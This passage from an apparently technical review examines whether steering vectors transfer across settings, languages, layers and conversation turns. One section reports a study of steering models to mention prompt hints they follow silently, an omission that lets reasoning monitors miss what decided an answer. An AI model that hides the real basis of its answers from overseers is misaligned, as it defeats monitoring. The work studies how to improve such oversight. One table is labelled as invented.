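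3. Apply every vector in every setting and measure the change from the unsteered model on the same prompts.
4. Repeat step 3 with random directions of the same length, and with vectors built after shuffling the labels of the examples.
5. Measure off-target effects, such as accuracy, repetition and the log-odds of unrelated word pairs.
6. Keep the result for each example as well as the average.

In step 4, shuffled labels are a stricter control than a random direction because a vector built from shuffled examples overlaps with the directions in which activations vary. A random direction in thousands of dimensions has little overlap with them.

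The averages are of limited use because the log-odds can rise by 1 on average whether they rise by 1 on every example or rise by 3 on two thirds of the examples and fall by 3 on the rest.

In this table, all numbers are invented and stand for changes in log-odds:

| Vector built from | Applied to letters | Applied to news | Applied to fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| news | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
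| fiction | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| random directions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The diagonal entries, which run from 2.0 to 0.1, are the effects of vectors applied in the same setting where they were built. They show whether steering works in a setting at all, which it does for letters and news but not for fiction.

We can separately test whether a vector built in another context works as well as one built in the target context by comparing the cells within a column. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the letters vector has (1.1 − 0.2)/(1.2 − 0.2) = 90% of the news vector's effect on news, and the fiction vector has 10%. The fiction column can't be used to measure transfer, because the fiction vector has no effect on fiction for the others to match. It still works well on letters, so a vector that fails in its own context isn't necessarily a bad vector.

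### Steering models to mention a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran tests of this kind on steering vectors meant to make Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B mention hints they were given more often. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model may follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. People who monitor the reasoning will then miss what decided the answer.

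Each question was multiple-choice and came with a hint towards a wrong option. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, a piece of grading code, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers compared all four hints on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the professor hint, they also compared GPQA with MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles). They built vectors in four ways:

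- Contrastive: the average activations for reasoning that mentioned the hint, minus the average for reasoning that didn't.
- Synthetic: the same subtraction, but with text written from templates.
- Optimised, specific: a vector trained to make the model produce text that mentions the particular hint.
- Optimised, generic: a vector trained towards a single fixed text, in which the model resolves to consider any hints in the problem.

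Steering had almost no effect on Gemma-3 4B, and Qwen-3.5 9B responded slightly and only on GPQA. The results for Gemma-3 12B, with home-built contrastive vectors and the professor hint, were:

| Dataset | Layer | Change in share mentioning the hint (90% interval) | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Hint followed but not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | +0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.31 → 0.05 |
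| BBH | 3 | +0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.33 → 0.23 |
| GPQA | 15 | +0.06 ± 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.39 → 0.37 |

The last column is calculated only over the answers that followed the hint. It matters most for monitoring, and it improved a great deal only on MMLU. On GPQA, most of the additional mentions were in answers that did not follow the hint. The vectors did not make the model rely on hints more. The share of answers that followed the hint went from 0.32 to 0.35 on MMLU and from 0.66 to 0.62 on GPQA. Accuracy fell by 0.07 on MMLU and barely changed elsewhere.

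On GPQA, the effect also varied with the hint, from +0.01 for the grading code to +0.18 for the unauthorised access. The average over the four hints was +0.07.

Where steering worked, it hardly mattered where the vector came from. Across all three models, the effect of a vector borrowed from another hint had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of the vector built for the hint being tested. For vectors borrowed from another dataset, the correlation was 0.97. A borrowed vector's effect had a correlation of only 0.11 for hints and 0.22 for datasets with its effect in the setting it came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no effect on their own datasets but still slightly increased mentions on GPQA.

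Some of this agreement is an artefact, because all the cells in a column use the same questions and the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happens to mention few hints, every vector in that column looks good. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the home-built vector on one half of the questions and the effects of the borrowed vectors on the other half. This gave correlations of 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets. After they corrected for the noise in these smaller samples, both were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for hints is imprecise.

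A more serious gap is that the researchers never steered with random directions. If adding any vector of that size made Gemma-3 12B mention hints more often on MMLU, the table would look the same. This is a real possibility, because vectors at right angles to each other had similar effects and tripling the strength changed almost nothing. At strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, the change was +0.28, +0.26 and +0.28 on MMLU, and +0.04, +0.06 and +0.04 on GPQA. A vector that shifts the log-odds of mentioning the hint should have a larger effect at greater strength. The model may have been close to its ceiling on MMLU, where it mentioned the hint in 89% of steered answers, but on GPQA it did so in only 62%.

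The MMLU results are evidence against this explanation. About ten times as many answers started mentioning the hint as stopped, and undirected noise would probably not be so one-sided. On GPQA, 22% started and 16% stopped, so noise could account for most of the changes.

The differences between datasets are hard to interpret too. The researchers chose the layer for each setting by how well a probe there detected mentions of the hint, so the three effects in the table come from three different layers. These probes fitted their training data perfectly, and their accuracy on new data did not predict how well steering worked. A single unvalidated model judged whether each answer mentioned the hint.

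### Aligned vectors and transfer

How similar two vectors were in direction did not reliably predict whether steering transferred between their settings. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the professor, metadata and unauthorised-access hints had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, while the grading-code vector was slightly opposed to all three. Among datasets, the GPQA and MMLU vectors were aligned (0.78). The BBH vector was nearly at right angles to both but still increased mentions on MMLU. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from the three datasets were moderately aligned (0.33 to 0.46), but steering had almost no effect.

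These comparisons mix vectors from layers as far apart as 12 and 41, and most of the unaligned vectors come from very early layers. When the researchers rebuilt the synthetic vectors at a common middle layer, the average cosine between hints was 0.88 in both Gemma models, but steering worked in only one of them. This alignment may come mostly from the shared templates.

In all three models, the optimised vectors had cosine similarities of no more than 0.04 with the contrastive and synthetic vectors. Their effects were still comparable to those of the other vectors, as expected if many different vectors can have the same effect on a single measure.

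*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found the opposite pattern. The researchers improved a model on one topic at a time with reinforcement learning, then trained steering vectors to reproduce the improvement. They divided each transferred gain by the gain from training directly on the target topic, to separate poor transfer from steering that doesn't work on that topic at all. Vectors for similar topics transferred better, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation. All the vectors came from the same procedure in the same model, so alignment may well predict transfer under those conditions but not when vectors differ in method or layer.

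### Different prompts for the same behaviour

Braun kept the behaviour the same and varied only the prompts that produced the vector. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. The seven types of prompt used different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Braun then tested every vector on the same questions.

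For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. They were about equally effective on average, and the same behaviours were largely easy to steer across prompt types, with correlations often above 0.8. Their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while steering the model on different questions.

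The effects were also unreliable within each behaviour. Depending on the prompt type, steering moved 29% to 43% of questions in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%, where 50% is chance level.

Braun found that behaviours tend to be hard to steer when the individual differences between training activations agree poorly with their average, which is the steering vector. They also tend to be hard to steer when the activations of positive and negative training examples overlap along that vector.

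The first sign is closely related to the length of the vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their mean cosine with the average would be one divided by this ratio, so about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. The typical cosine between two individual differences would be the square of that, so about 0.25 for the easiest and less than about 0.06 for the hardest. The differences are therefore far from parallel even for the behaviours that steer well.

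Part of the correlation between the predictors and effect size is automatic, because Braun applied each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with inconsistent differences also got weaker steering. The correlation with the share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because at small strengths a vector's length doesn't affect the direction of the change. The predictors also don't work for choosing between prompts. Adding instructions and worked examples made the differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable. The differences presumably agreed more because every prompt contained the same added text.

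Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

Here μ is the steering vector. Steerability is how fast the log-odds of the desired answer rise with steering strength. Its correlation with the ratio was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model, and was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or for the layer. The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the vector, so some of this correlation may again be automatic.

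To find out why the ratio works, they simulated activations with a known concept direction and a random mixture of other directions. The ratio closely tracked how well μ recovered the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was unrelated to how much the directions overlapped (−0.01). They conclude that steering works to the extent that the examples reveal the right direction. But in the simulation the other directions were random noise, which averages out with enough examples. Braun found that 150 examples gave a stable vector for most behaviours, including many where steering worked badly. So in real models, steering is more likely to fail because the examples consistently differ in something besides the concept, or because the concept has no single direction.

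Both studies tested their vectors on new questions from the same dataset, so their predictors indicate whether steering works in a given setting. Whether they also predict transfer is still unknown.

### Why effects vary by example

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some of this variation cannot be predicted. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so a vector for one concept also contains parts of others. In their account, each example has its own best direction, the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector usually deviates from that axis, and the deviation can help or hinder the concept depending on which other concepts the vector contains. Different mixtures of concepts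 can add up to the same difference vector, so we cannot tell from the vector alone whether the deviation will help or hinder.

They tested this on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 concepts. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the plain prompt from those for the same prompt with an instruction to express the concept. They also recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. If prompts with similar differences responded similarly to steering, those prompts should need similar strengths. In the results they present for Gemma, the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

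Concepts must overlap, but overlap alone does not make a steering vector's effect vary from text to text. At the last layer, overlap only causes side effects, which are the same in every text and therefore predictable. Variation in the size of the shift has to come from the layers between the steered one and the last.

The measurement also can't distinguish prompts that shift by different amounts from prompts that start at different log-odds. Suppose a vector adds 4 to the log-odds of a concept per unit of strength in every prompt. A prompt that starts at −2 reaches even odds at a strength of 0.5, and one that starts at −8 reaches them at a strength of 2, even though the vector shifts both equally. Measuring the change in log-odds for each prompt would avoid this problem. Braun did so and still found many questions whose log-odds moved in the wrong direction, so the shift does vary between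 prompts.

If the best vector differs between prompts, a vector made for each prompt should beat a single vector for the concept. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce steering vectors from a description of the desired concept. One version received only the description, and another also received the steered model's activations on the prompt. They were scored from 0 to 2 on a scale that combines how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's request and how fluent it is. On concepts not in the training data, the first version scored 0.37 and the second 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.63 and 0.93. Adding the prompt's activations improved the scores, but the gain could come from adjusting the vector's strength as well as its direction.

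### Transfer across languages and tasks

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, test transfer across languages most completely. They built vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages by subtracting the average activations for literal image captions from those for figurative sentences. Four models then continued literal captions in each language, and a language model judged whether each result contained the intended figure of speech.

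Over 408 combinations of model, figure of speech, source language and target language, borrowed vectors raised the share from 12.1% to 20.4%. The rise was statistically significant in 233 of them, and there was a significant fall in 6. Metaphor gained the most (17.2 percentage points) and sarcasm almost nothing (1.0). The table has the shares for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

| Target language | Unsteered | Random direction | Home-built vector | Borrowed vectors | Average of the other languages' vectors | Home-built vector without that average |
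|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 8.2 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Random directions did very little, so the effect depends on the direction of the vector. The study of hints lacks this control. In English, Spanish and German, borrowed vectors worked better than home-built ones. The last two columns come from splitting each home-built vector into a shared part, which lies along the average of the other languages' vectors, and a remainder. In English, Spanish and German, the shared part produces nearly all of the effect. In Chinese and Italian, the remainder is also effective, so part of the effect is specific to each of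 those languages.

The shared direction may not be specific to one figure of speech. Vectors for the other figures also raised the share of the intended figure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors can reflect genre and wording. Steering made the texts less coherent on average.

They distinguish between languages that supply good vectors and languages that respond well to steering. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the share in other languages by 18.9 points on average, and German vectors by 6.7. Part of this gap arises because each average leaves out the source language. The Bengali average omits Bengali, the least responsive target, and the German average omits German, the most responsive. Based on the gains in the table, Bengali vectors would still average about 13.5 points and German vectors about 9.5 if all the sources were equally good. That difference is roughly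 a third of the observed gap.

Sentiment seems to be even more uniform across languages. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), vectors from single languages had cosines between about 0.94 and 0.99 with a multilingual vector in three models. Javanese was the least aligned in two of them. If the multilingual vector pools the same languages, that alone would produce some alignment, but five unrelated vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of only about 0.45 with their average.

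Moving a vector to a different task seems to be harder. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built vectors for traits of writing style and then used them for summaries and emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger than in the original setting. A steering strength that works in one task can therefore be too low or too high in another.

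### Transfer across layers

A vector that works at one layer can fail at another. Billa uses little compute to predict where steering will succeed, by applying the model's output vectors directly to the activations at each layer, as if that layer were the last. Over 24 concepts in five models, the best accuracy of this readout had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. The readout also predicted which layer to use, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. In two small models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the models' completions, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

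This fits the log-odds theory well. Where a concept can already be decoded with the output vectors, the softmax identity holds at least roughly, and adding a vector should have much the same effect as it would at the last layer. An ordinary probe has no such connection to the output, which may be why high probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict successful steering.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layer 18 to 25. The vector itself therefore had to remain until the late layers, because nothing the intermediate layers had computed from it could sustain the effect.

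Adding a vector at more layers can make steering less effective. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), steering at layers 18 to 20 of a 36-layer model matched an author's style 36.0% of the time, but steering at all 36 layers matched it only 2.5% of the time. A single style vector moved the activations by about a third of their length, so adding it at every layer probably pushed them far outside their normal range.

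### Transfer over long conversations

A direction's meaning can change within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model conversations written in advance, including one in which it appears to claim that it is conscious and one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it classified true answers as false and false answers as true.

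The reversal did not come from one poorly trained probe. The training data included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of every answer, so that the probe would not simply follow the model's behaviour. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the direction flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories on similar topics had much less effect. The researchers suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. The model's answers also changed. In the conversation about spiritual powers, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on related questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

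In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. They note that this does not directly show that the directions in their other experiments cause the model's answers, because they steered at a different position in the text.

Other tests found that steering gets weaker or less fluent as a conversation goes on. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) followed five concepts over 20 turns in Qwen3-8B. With an ordinary vector of average differences, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, which uses a subspace, and from 91% to 71% with a written instruction at the start. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended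 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the method that pushed Llama-3.3-70B furthest along the steering vector raised the share of repeated four-token sequences from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn in one of two tests, but the share stayed below 5% in the other.

A decline over many turns can have two causes. The model may represent the concept differently later on, or its own steered replies may accumulate in the context and compound the effect. *DIAL* (2026) compares requests made within a conversation with the same requests made on their own. Its trained steering method scored 0.65 lower within the conversation, so the requests themselves did not cause the drop. Training on longer contexts reduced it. One could tell the two causes apart by replaying a fixed, unsteered conversation and steering only at the turn of interest.

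### What each result suggests

The log-odds condition concerns the last layer, so steering in the middle layers tests it only indirectly. In the table, "aligned" means that the vectors from two settings have a high cosine similarity at the same layer, and "transfers" means that a vector built in one setting works about as well in another as a vector built there.

| Aligned? | Transfers? | What this suggests about the log-odds condition | Next test |
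|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Unclear, because the home-built vector fails too | Nothing | Ask for the behaviour in the prompt. If the model complies, try other layers and strengths. |
| Yes | Yes | It may hold, or the log-odds of different pairs may at least be proportional. A shared difference in genre or wording would look the same. | Steer with random directions and shuffled labels, then make a log-odds table with new word pairs. |
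| Yes | No | Little. The later layers probably treat the two settings differently. | Rebuild both vectors at the last layer. If they transfer there, the layers in between are the cause. If not, test the shared and unshared parts of the vectors separately. |
| No | Yes | Little, because different vectors can shift the same word pairs equally. Any push might also have this effect. | Steer with random directions, then compare the two vectors on individual examples and unrelated words. |
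| No | No | It may fail, with log-odds that depend on the setting as well as the concept. The examples may also differ in more than the concept. | Make a log-odds table for both settings. If the word pairs agree, rebuild the vectors from better-matched examples. |
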